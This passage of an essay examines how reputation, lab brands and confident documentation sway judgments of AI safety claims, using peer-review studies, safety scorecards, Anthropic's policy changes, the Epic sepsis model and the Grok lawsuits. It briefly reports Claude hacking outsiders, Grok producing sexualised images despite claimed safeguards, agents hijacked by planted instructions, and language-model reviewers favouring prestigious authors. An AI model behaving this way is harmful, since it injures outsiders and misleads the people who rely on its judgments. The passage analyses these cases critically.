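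These estimates are less secure than those from the Nobel experiment, because famous authors may write better papers. Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for quality using the blinded reviewers' scores, but the scores from two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors' papers are better in ways that these scores miss, the difference will look like favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that under plausible conditions, including measurement error, the test could find bias too often when there was none. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names favoured papers from top institutions when bidding.

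Older results are mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe a trial with 1,498 papers at an economics journal. Hiding names made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions, but authors from institutions in between did better when reviewers could see their names. A Nobel laureate's name can have a large effect, but an ordinary good reputation probably has a smaller one, and sometimes none.

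### How far hiding the name helps

Peer review's usual remedy is blinding, or hiding authors' names from reviewers. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) studied 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that introduced blinding in 2018. After that change, scores fell for the third of papers whose authors had the most citations and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance decisions did not change significantly either, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway.

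Reviewers also disagreed more when they couldn't see authors' names. Sun and colleagues had predicted this because they thought reviewers would agree more easily about a name than about a paper's contents. If they are right, then when experts know who wrote a paper, some of their agreement is about the author rather than the work, and a buyer who treats their opinions as independent will be too confident.

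Blinding also fails when reviewers guess who wrote the paper. In a randomised trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified anonymous papers' authors with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for authors with at least 100 publications, so blinding is least reliable for the people whose names probably matter most.

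A lab's safety report is even harder to anonymise. Even if someone deleted Anthropic's name from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the product features, the earlier models and the tests would still identify the company. A buyer also needs to know whose report it is, so that she can tell who gains if she believes it and whom to hold responsible if it is wrong. The American Economic Association stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2011, partly because reviewers need the names to assess conflicts of interest.

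Parts of an evaluation are easier to blind. A buyer's colleague could run the same attacks on two coding agents, label the transcripts A and B, and give them to an engineer who doesn't know which is which. A simpler scoring system might also help. When ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores in 2020, authors' prestige had less influence on acceptance. Sun and colleagues suggest that a fine scale gives reviewers more room to express slight preferences for well-known authors. Other things may have changed that year, but a buyer can easily replace marks out of ten with a few specific yes-or-no questions.

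### When the reviewer is a language model

A practitioner without time to vet a tool or paper can ask an AI model to do it, but a name can affect the model's judgment too. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only the author details. Each paper appeared under eight high-ranked and eight low-ranked universities. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but the rest tended to favour the higher-ranked university. Among accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked university the higher score in 25% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7%. The figures were 15% and 6% for GPT-4o mini, and only 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

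The final scores showed only part of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it produces one, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average. Ministral 8B's final scores favoured the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 1.5%, but its averages favoured the stronger one in 69% and the weaker one in 27%. The percentages for the averages count even a difference of a hundredth of a point, so they indicate the direction of the preference better than its size.

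Every model also tended to give higher scores to an author with 100 papers at top venues than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. Some models gave the author's affiliation as a reason. One wrote of Carnegie Mellon University, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, attributed to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities. The little-known universities lowered quality scores by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. They also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, though the researchers consider this result fragile. These effects are much smaller than that of Smith's name.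 But the papers were all good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and a university is a weaker cue than a Nobel Prize.

The models in both audits are now old, and neither audit included safety claims. A buyer can audit the model she uses by submitting a vendor's document several times under a famous lab's name and several times under an invented one. If the verdict changes, she should remove the name. Howell and colleagues expect this to work better than telling a model to be fair, because other studies found that such instructions had superficial or unstable effects. But removing the name may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini identified who really wrote six of the ten papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts, and a model might recognise a well-known system card just as easily.

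### The case for using the name as a shortcut

A higher rating under Smith's name doesn't prove that reviewers made an error. A rational reviewer who believed that laureates write better papers on average, and who wasn't sure she had caught every mistake, might also have rated the paper higher. Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment because the papers were identical, so prestige carried no information about them, but only the experimenters knew that.

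The size of the gap is harder to defend. A reviewer has already read the paper, so the name should matter only if a laureate's paper is more likely to be sound than a novice's paper that reads equally well. In the Nobel experiment, the odds of avoiding rejection were about 6.5 times higher under Smith's name than under Inoua's. The difference in soundness would have to be large to justify that, and none of these experiments measured it. The name should also count only once. If three reviewers each give Smith extra credit, and the editor adds more after reading their reports, the same prize has counted four times.

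None of this shows whether reviewers who use names make better decisions overall. Okike's reviewers gave higher marks to a study with known errors when it carried famous names, but relying on names can fail in one case and still work on average. Sun and colleagues found that papers ICLR rejected after it introduced blinding attracted fewer citations within two years than papers it had rejected before, which suggests that blinded reviewers were better at spotting weak work. This is only weak evidence against relying on names, because citations are a crude measure of quality and authors also changed when they posted their papers online in the year blinding began. Sun and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the removal of biases other than author prestige.

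Language models' shortcuts may also rest on false beliefs. When Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model to invent academic CVs, it gave tenure, a permanent post, far more often to people at the prestigious universities. In the United States, however, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

### Standing carried from one field to another

Names are most misleading when the reputation comes from a different kind of work. Observers attribute a person's visible success to a general quality such as brilliance or rigour, then expect that quality to produce right answers elsewhere. People who repeat the expert's opinion may mention a prize without saying what it was for, so listeners can't tell that the expert has changed subject. Halo effects can also affect commercial decisions. Huber and colleagues cite a study of how a university's prestige influences the licensing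 of its inventions.

A good statistician can recognise a bad sample in almost any field, and a person who admits mistakes in one job will probably admit them in the next. Detailed knowledge of one subject usually doesn't carry over to another, so a buyer should work out whether she is relying on someone's general abilities or their detailed knowledge.

A reputation earned for one kind of work can also carry over to another in the same field. The first person to draw attention to a danger may become the one people ask how likely it is, although estimating its likelihood requires different skills.

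### Replacing fame with a track record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the concern that advanced AI could destroy humanity. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than to other smart people who had thought about it for a long time. Yudkowsky was warning of danger, not claiming that a product was safe, but both kinds of claim raise the problem of how far to trust a famous name.

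Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's past predictions instead of relying on his reputation. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that a few programmers with little computing power could create an AI that improved itself and suddenly transformed the world. Garfinkel thought the following decade was evidence against this, because progress took enormous amounts of computing power and data. He also listed two arguments about AI risk that he believed Yudkowsky had treated as stronger than they were, and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly acknowledged his mixed record.

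Garfinkel admitted that he had chosen unfavourable examples and that a full survey would look better. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. The selection is a serious weakness, because a list of misses can't show how often someone is right. Also, a newcomer can score only the first two predictions, by checking the date. To judge the rest, she would have to understand the technical arguments, which is the difficulty Levy raised about novices and track records.

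The main critic in the comments was Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but considered him one of the best thinkers in the world on a very hard subject. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and argued that many people with cleaner records had never made a bold prediction. Ngo also warned that judging people by their failed predictions rewards those who report a cautious blend of everyone's views, and newcomers then defer to people who are themselves deferring. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas very seriously.

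Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without giving reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, gave the example of a funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, a figure Shah had heard second-hand attributed to Yudkowsky, preventing such a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with more than half of cases if the risk from AI is below 50%.

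Ngo answered that the funder should divide her money among the plans that different experts recommend, giving more to the experts she trusts more, rather than adopt anyone's numbers directly. Shah agreed this was reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one expert's share from 50% to 30% still moves a fifth of the money, so the funder still has to decide how much to trust each expert. Shah thought the best guide would be the results of an expert's past advice, but that these were extremely hard to assess, and that past beliefs were much easier to check, though a poorer guide.

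How practitioners should judge an expert's track record depends on what they need from the expert. A security team deciding which attacks to test should follow Ngo and listen to people who have spotted dangers early, even if some of their alarms were false, because an unnecessary test usually does much less harm than a missed vulnerability. A buyer who needs to know how likely an agent is to fail should follow Garfinkel and look at the expert's past predictions about similar systems, including the correct ones, and at how confident the expert was in each. Often no such record exists, but the buyer can start one by writing down the expert's prediction about this agent and comparing it with the trial result.

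## What a lab's brand says about the safety of its products

Unlike most individual experts, a lab sells the product it vouches for. A buyer who has never opened a system card may still feel she knows which labs are careful, and may extend that feeling to a particular safeguard, such as a coding agent's filter against planted instructions. Sometimes her good impression of the company spreads to everything it makes. At other times she reasons that the company has too much to lose by lying about the filter. That reasoning is much better than relying on an impression, but it works only if someone would catch the lie.

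### How a good impression spreads

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. Most denied that liking or disliking him had affected these judgments, so asking a buyer whether a lab's name has swayed her is unlikely to reveal much.

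Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, found that people thought a company's products worked better after learning that it gave to charity, even when they could try the products themselves. The effect shrank when people suspected the company of acting out of self-interest. The experiments didn't test AI safety claims, but people could plausibly think a lab's safety filters work better because it publishes essays on the dangers of AI.

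A model's capability can also create a halo effect: people may assume that an agent that writes excellent code would also spot a trick. Anthropic's Opus 5 did far better in the browser test than in the coding test. Because the brand was the same in both, a buyer could not have used it to predict which result to expect.

A good general impression of a company is some evidence that its products are safe, because a company that hires good testers for one product probably has them look at others. But the buyer still has to ask whether they tested the safeguard she is relying on, and she may skip that question if she already thinks well of the company.

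### What a company stands to lose

Economists have a more favorable account of brands. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that sellers keep promises no court enforces because customers pay extra to a seller they trust, and a seller they catch cheating loses that extra income for good. Money spent on building a brand works like a deposit, because the seller can't recover it once the brand is ruined.

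To apply this to a safety claim, let G be what the company gains by overclaiming, V the value it would lose if exposed, and q the chance that somebody detects the false claim and attributes it to the company. Overclaiming earns G − qV on average, so honesty pays when

qV > G.

If V is 500 million dollars and G is 50 million, q must exceed 0.1. A bigger brand doesn't necessarily help, because the gain from overclaiming tends to grow with the company. If both figures were ten times larger, q would still have to exceed 0.1.

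A company that overstates how well its coding agent resists hijacking is penalized only if an attack succeeds, the customer notices, somebody traces the loss to the agent rather than to a careless employee, and the public connects it with what the company said. Suppose the chances of these steps, each given the previous ones, are 60%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Then q, the chance of a penalty, is about 0.07, and overclaiming benefits the company.

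Failures are even harder to detect when they are rare. If a company claims that its safeguard fails once in a million uses but the true rate is ten in a million, a customer who uses it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 99% if the claim were true. Her clean record is therefore almost no evidence for the claim. Delay also weakens the deterrent. If exposure comes ten years later and the company discounts future losses by 10% a year, the 500 million counts as about 193 million today, and q must exceed 0.26. The executives who approved the claim may have left by then.

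Outsiders also need evidence to check a claim against. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 out of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results, and that 23 of the agents had no published data from third-party testing. Vague wording also protects a company from being checked. Nobody can disprove OpenAI's phrase "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", whereas anyone with the same list of attacks could rerun a test and dispute a failure rate of 1%. A company's brand should therefore add more to a buyer's confidence in a precise claim than in a vague one. Even then, the brand only gives the company a reason to be honest, which doesn't prevent it from being mistaken.

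### Brands against records

A buyer who wants more than an impression of a large lab can read its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%.

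The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the newest broad scorecard. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Five companies appear in both exercises.

| Company | Framework score, overall | Framework score, risk governance | Index grade, overall | Index grade, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
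| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

Anthropic ranked first, as its reputation would suggest, but ranking first doesn't mean its framework is good. Google DeepMind ranked lower than its reputation would suggest. On risk governance, its framework scored below those of the chip maker Nvidia (23%) and the South Korean internet company Naver (18%), which most buyers wouldn't consider leaders in AI safety. Google DeepMind also finished just behind Meta overall, although the index put it well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only written commitments, and that Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also give credit for safety research and model cards.

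Neither exercise measures whether a product is safe. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so a careful company could score worse than a careless one that had written a more detailed document. They also checked whether a process existed but not whether it was any good, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Their scores for Anthropic apply to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

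The index covers conduct as well as promises, but its grades are averages of reviewers' opinions. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades for disclosure without making their models more dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the scores don't certify how individual models perform in production. For example, readers can't use a B in governance to estimate how likely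 a coding agent is to follow malicious instructions in a web page.

The scores are better for judging whether a company's promises are firm. The institute also hopes the index will put "reputational pressure" on companies, which in the formula means raising q and V.

### Promises that changed

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and an Axios report both covered the same study, which found that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. A reader who came across the study and both news reports had still seen only one piece of evidence.

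Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, interviewed Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index. Nong said Anthropic had once pledged to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but would now consider pausing only if its competitors did too. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its pledge, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped theirs.

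Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied levels of capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the old commitment as one to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but its tests couldn't settle whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the policy would eventually have required, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined those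 later safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but that this would have betrayed the policy's intent.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is coherent, but the pledge was worth having mainly because it was supposed to hold when competitors pushed ahead, which they were always likely to do.

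Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published goals, which it calls nonbinding and grades itself on, and with risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, so the change is little evidence that the company misreports test results. But it is strong evidence that a lab may not keep a promise to make large sacrifices in the future.

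### The dispute over Anthropic's reputation

Anthropic's critics draw a wider conclusion. The day before the company went public in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. These signatures are also reputation cues, because a thousand endorsements of one text don't amount to a thousand separate inspections of the company.

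So8res (2026) made the argument in more detail in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Leaders of AI labs admit to a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and justify building them by saying that others would do it less safely. So8res doesn't claim to know whether that is morally acceptable. But he argues that anyone who does it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to, and he thinks Anthropic falls short of that duty.

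The most specific charges came from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several of Calvin's nine charges concern speed, such as 500 billion dollars of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Others concern rules, including the lost pause commitment, a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on models used inside the company, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

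After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the best explanation was a faulty set-up, not "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. For a buyer deciding whether to believe Anthropic's safety claims, this should count for more than the computing deals, because the company had to retreat from a reassurance it gave to the people responsible for overseeing it.

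Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, that the policy changes gave Anthropic flexibility it needed, and that the company could have handled the letter, the bill and one other item better. His main defence was a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including backing a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strict filters on biology, delaying a model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also restated the company's "race to the top" strategy, in which a lab at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone. Anthropic's best evidence for this is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, though both have since loosened their pledges too.

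The list of sacrifices is the strongest part of the defence. A company that cared only about its image would choose gestures that required little sacrifice, so a large sacrifice is more likely from a company that means what it says. How much more likely depends on what other pressures the company faced. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If a company indifferent to safety would have had to do the same, a buyer can infer little about motive from the sacrifice.

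Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon provide evidence for both sides of the argument. In February 2026 the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models and lost the contract. Krishan discusses this refusal alongside a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use wouldn't violate the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. The red lines rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anyone who took "safe" to rule out more than these two uses was relying on the company's brand.

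Other reporters have asked whether the listing will change Anthropic. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, covered critics who expect the listing to test the priority the company places on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a split with the movement that helped create the company. In the formula, a public listing raises both V and G, so nobody can tell from the share price alone what its net effect will be.

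Anthropic discloses more than most of its rivals, has accepted losses to keep some of its principles, and leads both scorecards, and the outside evaluator METR has reviewed its risk reports. These are fair reasons to read its published results with some trust, but much weaker reasons to assume that its internal rules would stop it from doing something profitable and dangerous. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, claims significant progress but adds that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Her caution is sound, but the report that follows is still the company's assessment of itself.

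### Other labs by the same standard

Anthropic attracts this criticism partly because it made promises specific enough for people to tell if it broke them. Its rivals mostly do worse on the same test of whether a company made checkable commitments and kept them.

OpenAI earned the index's top result for risk assessment, helped by its varied use of external testers. But the reviewers also urged it to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad use begins. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta offers rewards for finding flaws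 that could contribute to catastrophe, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest mark for describing how harm might occur. But the index's reviewers found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what its staff have seen.

xAI does badly on almost any version of the test. It released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results, and its final framework left out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Mistral, which came last in the index, objected to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable point about product safety, since a customer's set-up can matter more than the maker's policies. It doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the safety framework it promised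 in 2024.

Companies across the AI industry often break their promises. According to second-hand figures in Longterm Wiki, 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House met an average of 53% of what was asked, with a range from 17% to 83%. For keeping model weights secure, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ so much from the companies' commercial conduct that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

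### How hospitals came to trust Epic's sepsis model

One hospital product has a long enough public history to show what happens when buyers rely on a vendor's name and an outsider later checks the vendor's claims. No AI lab's safeguard has such a history yet. The product's maker was a software company, not an AI lab, and made claims about accuracy rather than AI safety, but clinicians relied on the product to prevent deaths.

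Epic Systems sells electronic records software that many US hospitals use, and the software included a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

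Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model by 2021. It was built into software they already used every day, so there was little to install, and federal rules didn't require outside validation first. Medicare was also measuring how well hospitals treated sepsis, and the health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms. Epic's reputation presumably helped too, since hospitals already trusted the company with all their records, but nobody has separated that effect from convenience.

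*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. An alert roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly.

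Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The AUC also depended on the choice of measure, and was between 0.72 and 0.76 when Wong and colleagues scored predictions over the next four to 24 hours instead of a whole stay. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the AUC varied from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, so even an accurate figure from another hospital would have been a poor guide to how the model would perform in one's own.

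Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than chance, for predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness, when a warning would have helped most.

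Epic released a revised version in 2022. STAT reported that it used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. In giving that advice, Epic conceded much of the critics' case. The original model was still useful in one emergency department, where Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial that sent its alerts to doctors and pharmacists. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. Alerts from a weak model may still prompt staff to act sooner, but a hospital can find out only by measuring what happens to its own patients.

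Epic's brand did little to prevent any of this, and the formula may explain why. Sepsis kills many patients whom nobody could have saved, so a missed alert looks like bad luck, and q was low until someone with access to thousands of records analyzed them. V may have been low too, because replacing a records system can cost a large hospital group hundreds of millions of dollars, and few would do it over one disappointing feature.

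### Whether courts can raise the price of a false claim

If the market punishes false claims too rarely, the law might do more. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, the social network X and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. According to Robinson's *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (2026), the states allege that the companies told users the safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. No court has ruled on the allegations. A company spokesperson said the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards.

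Much of Oregon's case rests on statements of a kind that every AI company publishes. Oregon quotes X's "zero tolerance" rule for child sexual exploitation, terms of service that describe measures to limit undesirable outputs, and a Grok 4 model card that describes safeguards meant to refuse requests for child abuse material. It also says Elon Musk posted a misleading claim that he knew of "literally zero" nude images of minors made by Grok.

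Some of the states' evidence also needs care. A non-profit based its estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days on a sample and didn't assess consent. Citing the Washington Post, Oregon says that xAI's entire safety organisation was two or three people before the company launched its image generator. But the Post was describing a narrower AI safety team, and said that other people had safety duties too.

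Virginia claims only that the companies misrepresented their safeguards or concealed what they knew. Oregon argues that the companies claimed qualities their products lacked, did not disclose known defects, and made some design choices that were unconscionable in themselves. Penalties for each wilful violation can reach $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia.

Whether such sums deter anyone depends on how courts count violations. A penalty F changes the condition for honesty to q(V + F) > G. If the company in the earlier example, with V at 500 million dollars and G at 50 million, faced a q of only 0.05, F would have to exceed 500 million dollars. That would take more than 20,000 violations at Oregon's maximum or 200,000 at Virginia's. A few dozen misleading statements, counted as one violation each, would fall far short. Both states also want the companies to give up money they made through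 the alleged violations, which would reduce G, and a lawsuit can raise q by forcing a company to hand over internal records that customers would not otherwise see.

The suits could also lead companies to publish less. If a court treats a sentence in a model card as a promise to consumers, a cautious lawyer may advise deleting it, and buyers would lose information along with the false reassurance. Deleting such sentences would be less help against Oregon's claims about hidden defects and unconscionable design, which could succeed even against a company that had said nothing about safety.

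## Confident documentation and what it is worth

Oregon's case against the makers of Grok relies partly on a model card. For many products, a model card is the most detailed account a buyer can find. A buyer who can't follow all of it may judge it by its length and how confident its writers sound. Psychologists have studied how people respond to confident advisers, and software researchers have studied which models have the fullest cards, but neither group tested AI safety claims.

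### How people judge a confident adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and two showed that confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

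People tend to find a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, but this reverses when they learn that both made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, but when the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the sure witness less credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been wrong about something else that day, they believed the uncertain one more.

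This correction depends on someone seeing the mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs and then revise their guesses after hearing from an adviser. The researchers invented the advisers, so they could control whether a confident adviser was right. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and some never did. Others could find out by giving up a lottery ticket, and each photograph could earn them at most two. The table shows how far, on average, participants moved from their own guess towards the adviser's.

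| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| Available for one ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

With free feedback, the difference between the advisers could have been due to chance, and people mainly followed whoever was accurate. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers, whether or not those advisers were right.

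The group that had to pay to check is the most like a buyer with a system card, who could check a claim with enough time or money. In that group, 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever paid to check, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to look for the evidence that would have corrected them. Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one. Confidence made no difference among those who paid, although people who choose to check may be less impressionable to begin with.

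Guessing weights for a lottery prize is very different from buying software, but the correction should fail for the same reason in both cases. If nobody notices that an agent has been hijacked, its confident vendor never faces the penalty that the mistaken witnesses did.

The penalty also depends on how people express their confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that people who had overclaimed in words lost standing once others saw their results, while people who had only acted confident kept their advantage. Roddel (2018), in *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability*, explains that people who only acted confident could deny having claimed anything. A long, well-designed safety document may work similarly, since it can look authoritative without containing a sentence that anyone could prove false.

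Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the outcome was fairly certain. A lab that admits doubts may therefore seem more expert to reflective readers.

### Full model cards and popular models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, usually with a model card for each. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested whether the site's popular models are also good. They retested the 500 most downloaded models that label text as positive, negative or neutral, using tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. They then compared the models' rankings by downloads and by accuracy, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

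The correlation between a model's popularity and its performance was never higher than 0.27. When the researchers trained each model further on the test topic, as many users would, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.21, so on some texts the more popular models did slightly worse. On 1,000 newly collected Reddit comments, the correlation was again 0.27.

These figures probably understate how informative downloads are. The top 100 models accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so most of the ranking consists of models that hardly anyone uses. The researchers' main example of an overrated model ranked twelfth by downloads and 266th by accuracy on easy tweets. But it was built for German and the tweets were in English, so people may have downloaded it for a job it does well.

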